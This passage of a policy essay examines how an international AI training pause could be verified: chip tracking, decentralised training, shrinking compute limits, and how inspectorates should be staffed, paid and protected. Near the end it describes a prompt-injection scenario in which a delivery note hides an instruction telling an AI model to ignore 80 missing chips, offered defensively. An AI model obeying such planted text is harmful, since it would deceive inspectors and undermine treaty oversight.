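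Detection therefore depends partly on protecting the people who report secret operations. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the MIRI draft offers incentives and safe harbour to researchers who do so. A written promise of immunity would offer little protection in a dictatorship. Staff there would need a way to contact the inspectorate without going through their own government, and possibly a safe country for themselves and their families.

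A useful report contains something others can check, such as an address, a delivery date or a few serial numbers. Inspectors could also interview staff at declared sites one at a time and compare their answers with the records. If a warehouse manager remembers 500 chips leaving in March and the register shows no transfer, inspectors know which delivery notes to ask for.

Intelligence agencies can use human sources and intercepted messages to find sites that satellites would miss. But they may refuse to reveal how they found a site, and an accusation without evidence won't convince other governments. A tip is more useful if it leads to evidence that everyone can examine. In 2002, an Iranian exile group publicly named the undeclared nuclear site at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors saw the enrichment plant when they visited the following year.

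### Plan A and the missing 1.5%

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040: Plan A* estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

The plan's Covert Project Supplement gives the detailed method. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the plan, summarises the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A*. Most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The governments would then move the chips to licensed sites open to the other side's auditors, and control where new ones go.

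The estimate assumes that both governments order their companies to disclose their records, and that those records identify the current owners. It is therefore a forecast of what two cooperating governments could achieve, and nobody has tried it. The AI Futures Project is unsure of the figure, and the optimistic end of its 80% confidence range leaves only 0.1% of the world's computing capacity unmonitored.

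Converting 1.5% into a number of chips requires an estimate of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are roughly 3% of that stock, which implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for an earlier scenario, projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year from about 10 million in March 2025. That gives about 18 million by the end of the year, reasonably close to Epoch AI's figure. At the same growth rate, 22 million would become about 50 million by the end of 2026.

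Alexander also applies the 98.5% figure to China's chips alone. China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI's figures, including the median estimate for smuggled chips.

| Untracked chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's stock, end of 2025 | 28,000 | 25 hours |
| 1.5% of the world's stock, end of 2025 | 330,000 | 2 hours |
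| 1.5% of the world's stock, end of 2026 (forecast) | 740,000 | 1 hour |

These times assume that all the chips work together in one place. A site with 330,000 H100s would need more than 400 megawatts and would be difficult to overlook. But the owner wouldn't need that many, because a thousand could finish the run in 29 days.

An estimate of 98.5% is therefore reassuring only for some purposes. Plan A aims to stop either country from secretly gaining a decisive lead. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors. Under the MIRI draft's far stricter limit, 80 H100-equivalents would be enough for one banned training run in a year. Investigators would have to find 99.9996% of the 22 million H100-equivalents to leave no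 more than 80 untracked.

The hidden chips would not wear out quickly either. At the supercomputing centre's failure rate, 98% would still work after five years. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested instead that most chips break after about five years, which would cripple a project that couldn't replace them. Older chips may fail more often, but a treaty shouldn't rely on hidden chips breaking.

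Few critics have tested the 98.5% figure itself. The ten main objections that Zvi collects in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* mostly concern politics, cost and the speed of AI progress. Friedman comes closer in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, where he objects that the parties would still have to trust each other's first declarations, and that the plan allows only about three years to go from immature prototypes to almost complete accounting of the world's chips. Sales records partly answer the first objection because they come from the sellers. But these records are weakest for chips that have changed owners several times, and a small error in counting those chips could use up the remaining 1.5%.

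### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could try to train one large model over the internet across many exempt sets of chips. The MIRI draft forbids linking them in this way, but each site on its own looks like a small, legal set.

To find out how serious this is, a MIRI researcher reviewed published experiments and built a simulator that extrapolates from them to much larger training networks. The results led MIRI to add a memory limit to the draft. A cluster now has to be declared if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if it is below the limit on computing capacity.

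The memory limit matters because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. The larger version of Nvidia's A100 has 80 gigabytes, the same as an H100, but less than a third of the H100's speed. A limit on computing capacity alone would exempt a site with 50 A100s, which have 4,000 gigabytes in total, but the memory limit reduces this to 16 A100s with 1,280 gigabytes. An exempt site can therefore hold only about an eighth of the ten terabytes or more that training a trillion-parameter model can require.

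MIRI's simulations suggest that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model in this way, and require five times as many sites. Such training would still be possible, but investigators would have more to find, because every additional site needs chips, electricity, an internet connection and maintenance.

MIRI expects the first count of existing chips to leave few available for such a network. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. If 10,000 people were involved and each had a one in a thousand chance of reporting it, then by the whistleblower formula at least one report would be almost certain. A challenge inspection at one site might also find traces of traffic to the others and expose the whole network.

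This is persuasive for frontier models, though MIRI's post summarises a research report that MIRI had not yet published, and the simulator extrapolates to sizes nobody has tried. According to Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips. If a frontier run takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the decentralised run took about 3 × 10^23, which is about a third of the MIRI draft's general limit and three times its limit for post-training. A run just above 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer sites and people than a frontier run, so investigators would depend much more on the first count and on sales records to detect it.

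Ordinary phones and computers are less of a concern. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's total, more than any government could organise secretly. If production were heading for about twice the present level, the plan might call for limiting it or redesigning the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

### Better algorithms and the shrinking limit

Even if investigators find every cluster above the limit, the exempt clusters become more dangerous as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take about 3.3 × 10^23 next year. Sixteen H100s would need five years to train that model with today's methods, but only 20 months with next year's. To keep the training time at five years, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five.

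How fast methods improve is very uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. The data predate much of the recent progress from reinforcement learning, and this measure may not capture such progress well.

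The following table shows what limit, in H100-equivalents, would give the same protection as 16 chips at the start.

| Years after the start | Halving every 14 months | Threefold fall every year | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Algorithmic progress may help small clusters less than the table suggests. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that about 90% of this progress depends on scale, meaning that new methods save much less computation in small training runs. If that is right, the limit could fall more slowly. A pause would probably also slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers could no longer test them in large training runs.

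To protect the compute limit, Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The second category would presumably include research on better ways to train models over slow internet connections, because these methods would weaken the limits on small sites.

It is unclear whether such a ban would work. One sceptic in the discussion of Plan A doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and had more confidence in governments' ability to control chips and factories. If a threefold improvement took two years instead of one, the limit would still have to fall to about five chips, only a year later than it would without the ban.

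Restricting research also has drawbacks. In response to a proposal for strict limits on sharing results, one Plan A author said the limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and companies' safety claims. Another participant warned that if Chinese officials were stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method researchers found, and each could use it in secret.

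Plan A instead requires companies to publish their methods, so that discovering new ones gives them less of a lead. Critics object that others could use the published methods to improve models they have already downloaded, and that companies would still benefit from being first. Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Without regulation or mandatory publication, governments would have to keep lowering the size limit. If they cut it to a third each year, it would fall to about a fifth of an H100 after four years, roughly the capacity of a high-end gaming computer.

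## Who employs the inspectors

If a chip balance comes out 80 short, or satellite pictures show an unexplained building, an inspector has to go and look. The inspector's employer decides where to send them and who reads their report.

### Three kinds of inspectorate

States can inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari contrast this with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the Chemical Weapons Convention created and whose roughly 100 inspectors are international civil servants. A treaty can also use inspectors from an existing organisation. The Non-Proliferation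 Treaty gave the IAEA much of its present work more than a decade after the agency was founded in 1957.

Suppose an inspector finds 80 chips missing at a Chinese data centre. If she works for the American government, she reports to it, and it can confront China, publish the finding, or keep quiet because it wants a trade deal. If she works for a treaty body, she tells its director, who takes the matter to a council of member states. If she is on loan from another organisation, she reports to that organisation's director, and the treaty has to specify which of her findings the treaty's members may see.

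| | States inspect each other | New treaty body | Existing organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives orders | the inspecting government | the body's director, under a council of members | the organisation's director, under its own board |
| Who sees the findings | the inspecting government | the director, then the council | the director and board, then the treaty's members |
| Who can block a visit | the host, by breaking the treaty | the host, and the council if it has a vote | the host, and possibly the organisation's board |

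Under the option in the last column, governments that have not joined the AI treaty could have a say in how it worked, because some of them may sit on the organisation's board.

A country can refuse to admit inspectors no matter who employs them. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year without needing anyone's vote. The two countries suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them.

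### What earlier treaties chose

In a two-day research sprint in April 2026, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues compared 99 mechanisms for checking compliance with arms-control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Their paper, *Who Watches?*, found that the number of parties to an agreement was the best predictor of who did the inspecting.

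| Inspectors | Bilateral mechanisms | Multilateral mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by the parties | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| From a body the treaty created | 3 in these two rows together | 10 (26%) |
| From an existing organisation | | 8 (21%) |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues have a practical explanation for this. Two states can arrange to inspect each other, but hundreds of such arrangements are hard to coordinate. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs. A neutral secretariat avoids this problem, and an accused state can't as easily dismiss its findings as politically motivated. Still, the parties did their own inspecting in just over half of the multilateral mechanisms. Under a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for example, members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact counted each other's tanks.

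Institutions do the verifying much more often when one state suspects another. They carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. If the 13 are among the 99 mechanisms, as the percentages suggest, then 9 of the 21 institutional mechanisms covered challenges, compared with 4 of the 78 that states ran themselves. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an inspectorate's credibility matters in hostile situations. They also found that institutional inspectors tended to get access to whole areas, while states' own inspectors examined individual items in more depth. A pause would need both access to whole areas, to search for hidden chips, and close examination of individual items, to check the chips in a rack.

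These figures show what governments agreed to, which may not be what worked. The database counts mechanisms, so a rule that led to hundreds of visits has the same weight as one that nobody used. There are about three mechanisms per agreement, and negotiators who chose one kind of inspector for one provision of a treaty probably chose the same kind for the others. The 61 bilateral mechanisms therefore represent far fewer than 61 separate decisions. Chennery and colleagues give the number of agreements as 31, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33. Neither group explains the difference, but it doesn't affect percentages calculated from the 99 mechanisms.

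The data also end before the most important bilateral inspections stopped. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that rebuilding the treaties of the superpower era is unlikely to work now that there are three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes. AI has only two leading powers, which makes the negotiation simpler. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits for nearly twenty years before agreeing to the inspections at Votkinsk, and the United States and China have never inspected each other under a nuclear arms treaty.

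### The council in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues' design combines a treaty body with inspection by states. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, sits at the top. It sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who runs the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. The council can act only by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the technical body.

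The technical body receives declarations, sets inspection standards and coordinates the work. National governments still do much of the inspecting. Each of the two powers runs its own verification effort, building on its intelligence agencies, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both. The two powers also supply the inspectors who approve training runs. The commentary mentions inspectors of the technical body too, but the draft doesn't specify how many the body would employ.

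Scher and colleagues think the two governments would insist on analysing the evidence themselves. This is realistic, because a government that fears a rival is secretly building a superintelligence won't accept a summary from an international agency.

The weak point is that challenge inspections also require consensus. If American intelligence finds a suspicious warehouse near Chongqing, China can block the inspection by voting against it. The United States would then have to rely on satellites, informants and its ability to persuade other countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

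The OPCW's rule hasn't solved the problem, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to use their right to request one when a great power backs the violator. In the MIRI draft, that power would also have a veto. The simplest fix would be to take the vote away from both the suspected state and its accuser. With only two members on the council, that would leave nobody to vote, so the council would need more members or the inspection would have to be automatic.

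### A new organisation, or companies first

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a purpose-built organisation modelled on the OPCW, particularly on the OPCW's work with industry. They would add a monitoring network like the one that uses 337 facilities around the world to detect nuclear tests. The network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites and follow up anomalies elsewhere. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to make the accusation.

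The emphasis on monitoring rests partly on the finding that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. This difference may reflect what the treaties covered more than who employed the inspectors. For example, a reactor that runs for decades is well suited to camera monitoring, whether an institution or another state owns the cameras.

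States would still gather their own intelligence alongside a treaty body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect states to do some monitoring of computation themselves, as they do with satellites, and therefore suggest that a multilateral AI treaty should protect these "national technical means" from interference. They regard this as new because all ten such clauses in their data come from bilateral treaties. The MIRI draft contains this protection. Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which is multilateral but has never entered into force, so the idea is less new than those ten clauses suggest.

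Chennery and colleagues recommend starting smaller, with near-term agreements that concentrate on oversight between one government and one AI laboratory while states prepare for an international inspectorate. This is attractive because a government can order a company on its territory to admit inspectors, and its officials would gain experience with equipment that has hardly been used outside research settings.

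But the data don't support the recommendation very well. They describe states inspecting other states, which is a different task from inspecting a domestic company. The results of domestic inspections would also be of limited use to a rival, because it would still have to trust the other government's officials. Oversight of companies helps a pause mainly if each government later lets the other check its inspectors' work.

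Scher and colleagues also sketch a hypothetical gradual start. The United States and China would first exchange confidential lists of data centres and announce large training runs to each other. They would then test their inspection methods together before offering them to other countries. This is slower than having each government inspect its own companies, but from the beginning it produces evidence the other side can use.

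### An IAEA for AI?

OpenAI's Sam Altman often mentions the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. *Foreign Affairs*, an essay published in Russian by Minval Politika, objects that nuclear material is much easier to track than the components of AI. It adds that states developed nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas private companies are building AI faster than states can regulate it. It also argues that the comparison overstates the success of nuclear governance, which is still disputed. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy similarly considers a counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the spread of AI is difficult to control.

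This is a strong argument against an agency that would control models and research, because both can be sent as files. It is weaker against one that counts chips, which are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. Private ownership isn't a decisive objection either, because the OPCW inspects commercial chemical plants and companies own many of the reactors that the IAEA inspects.

A more serious difference is that the IAEA mainly checks that states without nuclear weapons don't make any. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections voluntarily and choose which facilities to offer. A training pause would have to bind these two countries first, so the IAEA's experience in Japan or Brazil is poor evidence that international civil servants could police them.

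In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools to see which could work for AI, without taking a side on whether to create such an agency. One of the most promising is a database that collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Analysts, each responsible for several countries, then check the entries. An independent group could build a similar one for AI without anyone's permission, and it might help investigators find undeclared data centres.

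Krawec considers a full inventory of each data centre's hardware much less feasible for now, because it requires a central authority that can compel companies to report. A training pause needs this inventory because the chip register is based on it. So the parts of the IAEA that are easiest to copy are the ones that don't need an inspectorate.

The international bodies that people call for often have jobs other than verifying a limit on training. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body in an open letter. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), it would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of security incidents.

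Andersson Sundén and colleagues reject the idea of borrowing the IAEA's own staff. The agency has useful experience with seals and cameras, but its statute covers atomic energy, so its members would probably have to amend the statute. Its inspectors would also need new training, and a dispute over data centres could affect nuclear inspections.

### Independence and speed

An organisation with its own payroll can still come under pressure from its largest members. In 2002, the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the first Director-General of the OPCW, and a majority of the voting states, not counting abstentions, agreed. An international tribunal later ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. In the MIRI draft, the council can recall the Director-General, but it acts by consensus, so neither of the two powers on it could do so alone. For the same reason, the post could stay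 empty if they disagreed about a successor. Only the council's members fund the technical body, so either power could also cripple it by withholding its share.

Two governments can at least change the rules quickly when they agree. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely stayed the same since 1997, whereas AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General can immediately lower a compute threshold if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A body with 190 members could have the same emergency power, but its members would have to agree to delegate it. Many would worry about who would use it against them.

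National inspectors are quickest to send because their government already employs them. They also make the inspected party most nervous.

### Who gets the secrets

Inspectors on loan from governments may have two employers. In the 1990s, a United Nations commission searched Iraq for banned weapons, largely with experts lent by member states. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to spy on the Iraqi government. The commission's successor put its inspectors on the United Nations payroll. This doesn't stop a government from recruiting an inspector as a spy, but it means that inspectors no longer officially answer to their governments.

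The MIRI draft instead protects information by restricting inspectors, who may not take data or storage devices from a training site and, after a challenge inspection, may report only what is relevant to the agreement. Once information reaches the technical body, the body may not withhold any of it from the United States or China, so the inspectors on site are the last people who can hold anything back. The IAEA, by contrast, keeps states' declarations confidential, and its staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

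Full sharing would at least be mutual between the United States and China, but other countries would get less out of it. If France declared its data centres, American and Chinese intelligence agencies would receive the details, and France would have no right to see what the United States and China declared. Cryptographic commitments offer a compromise, because the technical body could give every member the code for its register and disclose individual entries only when an inspection required them.

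### Taiwan and other states with factories or data centres

Most states would have little influence under the MIRI draft. The council may invite selected countries to its debates, but they can't vote. All parties may recommend amendments, but the council can ignore them. A French company that wanted to train a medical model with 10^23 FLOP might need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, and a tariff dispute could delay one of the signatures. Scher and colleagues answer that a small council can act faster and can admit states with particular leverage.

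The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and South Korean companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory. Either country could demand a seat on the council in exchange for letting inspectors into its factories. Adding members would make the regime fairer, but each new member gets a veto, which would make it easier to block decisions. A purpose-built organisation with majority voting would avoid this problem, provided that the United States and China agreed to be outvoted.

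Countries that host foreign data centres need a different arrangement. A treaty between Washington and Beijing wouldn't give Chinese inspectors the right to enter an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The INF Treaty raised a similar problem, and Western European countries with American missiles on their soil signed side agreements consenting to visits by Soviet inspectors.

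Taiwan is the hardest case because TSMC is based there and China claims the island. Taiwan couldn't easily join a treaty as a state, and it would be unlikely to welcome inspectors employed by Beijing. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

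The analogy fails because the two inspectorates are controlled differently. China can't veto the IAEA's decisions alone, and the agency doesn't send Beijing everything it learns in Taiwan. The technical body in the MIRI draft would send Beijing everything it learns there, including production figures and possibly trade secrets from TSMC's factories. The draft also makes sales of chip-making equipment between parties subject to the council's consensus. China could therefore block the sale of TSMC's next lithography machine if Taiwan counted as a party, and the sale would be barred by default if Taiwan counted as an outsider.

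Taiwan would therefore need special terms before it let anyone in. Inspectors from third countries could work there on the treaty body's payroll and report only how many chips leave each factory and their serial numbers. Both governments would have to accept seeing less of the world's most important chip factories than of each other's data centres.

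## Recruiting, training and keeping inspectors

An inspector who counts chips at a TSMC factory has to understand how the factory works, but doesn't need to know how to train a large language model. Most jobs in an inspectorate would be like this. The table below lists the jobs that verifying a pause would create.

| Job | Main tasks | Needs frontier AI expertise? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and data-centre engineers | identify and count chips, look for hidden cables and rooms | no |
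| Equipment technicians | install, test and repair seals, cameras and meters | no |
| Network and security specialists | check taps for tampering, protect the inspectorate's own computers | no, though good ones are scarce |
| Machine-learning engineers | review training code, investigate failed re-execution, recognise disguised training | yes, for the hardest cases |
| Ledger auditors | reconcile the register with counts, transfers and sales records | no |
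| Interviewers and interpreters | question staff and compare their accounts | no, but they need the technical vocabulary |
| Lawyers | negotiate access and settle disputes about inspectors' rights | no |
| Analysts | search for undeclared sites in satellite images, trade data and news | for a few posts |

Inspectors who approve training runs under the MIRI draft need expertise in frontier AI, because someone who has never trained a large model could easily miss a forbidden method in thousands of lines of code. Repeating a declared job on a trusted machine is more routine, and once the software exists, an ordinary programmer could run the checks and pass failures to a specialist.

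Chemical weapons inspectors divide their work by speciality. A 2026 OPCW job notice, *Inspector (P-3)*, covers analytical chemists, chemical production technologists, weapons specialists, and health and safety specialists. The production technologists calculate mass balances, much as ledger auditors would do for chips. Applicants normally need a degree and at least five years' experience, but some weapons specialists can qualify with certified training and 11 years in the field instead. An AI inspectorate would benefit from the same flexibility, because someone who has installed server racks for 11 years may know more about where chips could be hidden than someone with a doctorate in machine learning.

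### The pay gap

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior machine-learning engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates recruit from fields with few other well-paid jobs, but AI companies would want to hire many of the people who could inspect them.

Official figures broadly confirm the range for inspectors. A new inspector usually starts at grade P-3. *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories*, from ICSC, the commission that regulates United Nations pay, sets the 2026 net base salary for that grade at $71,335 to $92,127. Inspectors also receive a supplement for the local cost of living, which is $35,382 for a P-3 post advertised in IAEA's *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)*.

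| Post | Calculation | Starting pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW inspector, P-3 | 12 × $8,727 | about $105,000 |
| IAEA inspector, P-3 | $71,335 + $35,382 | about $107,000 |
| Coordinator in the OPCW inspectorate, P-4 | 12 × $10,501 | about $126,000 |
| IAEA senior inspector, P-5 | $103,165 + $53,749 | about $157,000 |

The IAEA's figures are tax-free and exclude benefits such as a rental subsidy and an education grant. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give no source for the salaries at AI companies, which are probably before tax and may include shares. An engineer on $500,000 who paid 40% in tax would keep $300,000, nearly three times the starting pay of an IAEA inspector. At the same tax rate, an engineer on $3 million would keep about 17 times the inspector's starting pay.

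This gap matters mainly for posts that need frontier expertise. Tax-free pay of $107,000 could attract a good data-centre technician or auditor, but probably not someone who trains models for OpenAI, unless they have other reasons to want the work. Some might, since more than a thousand employees of AI developers signed the July 2026 statement on controlling the pace of automated research.

### Finding the scarce engineers

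The inspectorate could pay these engineers more. If 30 of 1,000 inspectors needed frontier expertise and earned $1 million each, they would cost $30 million a year, compared with about $104 million for the other 970 at the IAEA's starting pay. Governments could afford this, but the salaries wouldn't fit the United Nations scale, whose highest grade, for under-secretaries-general, has a net base salary of $173,372. A new treaty body would need its own scale, and its director would have to accept earning much less than some of the staff.

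Keeping an engineer on retainer is cheaper than hiring one full-time. An engineer on $1 million a year earns about $4,500 per working day, so one IAEA inspector's annual pay would cover about 23 days of work. That might be enough to review the code for several small training runs. But the engineer would spend the rest of the year working for an AI company, possibly a competitor of the one whose code they had reviewed.

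Secondment has a similar problem if the engineers come from companies. It would work better with universities and public research institutes, which could lend people for two years and keep their jobs open. A treaty body would also have to make sure seconded staff stopped taking orders from their home employers or governments. The IAEA, for example, forbids its staff to accept instructions from any other authority. National inspectorates would avoid this conflict because each government could second engineers from its own agencies.

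A reserve list of approved candidates would help when the inspectorate suddenly needs more people. The IAEA uses some recruitment rounds to build such a list for later vacancies. For AI inspections, people on the list would need a few days of training each year, because someone who last saw a data centre three years ago might not recognise the current chips.

Software could take over part of the auditors' work. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers, proposes using AI to extract data from states' declarations and look for inconsistencies. People would check the results, and the system would record who had approved each step. The working group recommends hiring data scientists and software engineers. It also recommends training existing staff, because experts in the subject are better at spotting an answer that makes no scientific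 sense.

The report also warns of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for an AI model in the material it reads. In a compute ledger, a delivery note could contain a line telling the model to ignore 80 missing chips. Simple arithmetic, such as the chip balance, should therefore run on ordinary software that both governments can check. AI could still help analysts sort news and company announcements. This already takes little time at the IAEA, where analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day on their open-source database, according to Krawec.

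### The seven-year limit

Good pay can't keep inspectors if the rules force them to leave. Professional staff at the OPCW can normally stay for no more than seven years in total, because its member states want it to remain a "non-career organisation". The turnover regularly opens posts to people from other countries and with newer skills, and it prevents a small group from running the inspectorate for decades.

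The OPCW limits how long inspectors can serve, so it loses experienced people, often several at once. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) records that 35 of the organisation's roughly 100 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the limit in 2023. Junior inspectors had also had fewer chances to gain experience because of the pandemic, so they were less ready than usual to take over.

The OPCW's member states have let former inspectors return since 2014. Returning inspectors can now stay for up to three years and fill at most 20% of inspector posts. In 2023, the OPCW also allowed up to ten staff members at a time to stay up to three extra years (OPCW, 2023). In 2025, it let former staff return for another seven years, normally after a three-year break, in no more than 20 posts (OPCW, 2025).

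These exceptions took a long time to negotiate. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) says some governments opposed wider rehiring because it might further disadvantage under-represented regions. Their concern is understandable, since a post that goes to a returning inspector isn't available to a newcomer. But OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) credits rehiring with a noticeable improvement in the organisation's work. It also reports that keeping the right mix of specialists is still difficult.

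An AI inspectorate with 1,000 people and a strict seven-year limit would have to replace at least 143 a year on average. But if it hired them all at the start, nobody would reach the limit for seven years, and then everyone would leave at once. It could avoid this by giving the first recruits contracts of different lengths, for instance between five and nine years.

The inspectorate could also move inspectors between sites instead of keeping their careers short. The IAEA rotates its nuclear inspectors between divisions, partly to keep them impartial. If AI inspectors changed sites every two or three years, they would have less time to become too friendly with an operator, and the inspectorate could keep them for longer than seven years. For auditors and technicians, this seems better than a short career limit. A short limit would do less harm for machine-learning engineers, whose knowledge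 becomes outdated faster.

### Nationality and the right to refuse inspectors

In 2001, the IAEA had inspectors of 69 nationalities. About 22% came from North America and 22% from the European Union, and 38% of those in the inspection divisions came from developing countries. To widen its pool of candidates, the IAEA runs a ten-month traineeship for young professionals, especially from countries with little or no nuclear industry. A similar programme could prepare people from countries without large data centres to become AI inspectors.

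Recruiting a neutral team would be harder for a dispute between Washington and Beijing. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from an inspection team. An AI treaty that copied this rule would exclude Americans and Chinese from the most important inspections, including many of the people who know how to train frontier models. The MIRI draft instead requires one inspector of each nationality to approve training runs. A mixed team is more practical in a bilateral dispute because each government can trust at least some of the inspectors.

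States usually also have the right to refuse particular inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government receives the names of proposed inspectors and has 30 days to reject any of them. It can't reject an accepted inspector after learning they are on the team for a coming inspection, which prevents it from removing the best expert at the last moment.

States can easily abuse the right to refuse inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, about a third of the most experienced group working there. An AI treaty could limit refusals to, say, one in ten of the people proposed each year, and require the refusing state to accept replacements with the same skills. The limit should apply to each speciality separately. Otherwise a state could accept every lawyer and technician but refuse all the machine-learning engineers.

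A government can also keep inspectors out by delaying their visas. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. By May 2025, 144 of the OPCW's 193 members had issued such visas, promised them, or granted a waiver. Another 29 issued visas for a year or less, and 20 had given no usable answer. Under an AI treaty, it would be safer for states to issue the visas when they accept the list of inspectors, long before anyone requests a visit.

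### Vetting, later jobs and immunity

An inspector in a data centre may see information worth billions of dollars to a competitor, so the inspectorate would have to look into candidates' finances, former employers and links to intelligence agencies. The IAEA may carry out reference and background checks, and its Board of Governors approves the assignment of inspectors. But an international organisation has no police force. It has to rely on governments for much of the information, and the government that knows most about a candidate may be the one that wants to place a spy.

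The inspectorate should limit the damage a dishonest inspector could do. Inspectors could work in pairs of different nationalities, leave their own phones and storage devices outside, and see only the records they need for the day's task. Working in pairs would also protect honest inspectors from false accusations, because each would have a witness.

Conflicts of interest need more attention than in nuclear inspection because many candidates will own shares in AI or chip companies. Candidates could sell these shares or transfer them to an independent manager who invests in other industries. Inspectors shouldn't inspect a company if they worked there in the past several years or have a close relative there.

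Under a seven-year limit, every inspector would need another job within seven years, and for a machine-learning engineer the most likely employers would be the companies under inspection. An inspector might overlook a small discrepancy to please one of them. Banning inspectors from working for an inspected company for a year after they leave would reduce this temptation, but the inspectorate would have to compensate them. Compensating 143 leavers at half the IAEA's starting pay would cost about $7.6 million a year, but engineers who could earn $1 million elsewhere would want far more.

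Inspectors also need protection from the state they inspect, which could otherwise arrest them as spies for photographing an undeclared server room. Chemical weapons inspectors have immunity similar to that of diplomats, and the inspected state may not seize their papers or samples. The OPCW's Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity if keeping it would obstruct justice and waiving it wouldn't harm the convention's work. An AI treaty should include such a waiver so that an inspector who sells a company's secrets can face trial. National inspectors would need the same protection, but their own government would decide on waivers, which is one reason the inspected state might trust them less.

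### How nuclear and chemical inspectors train

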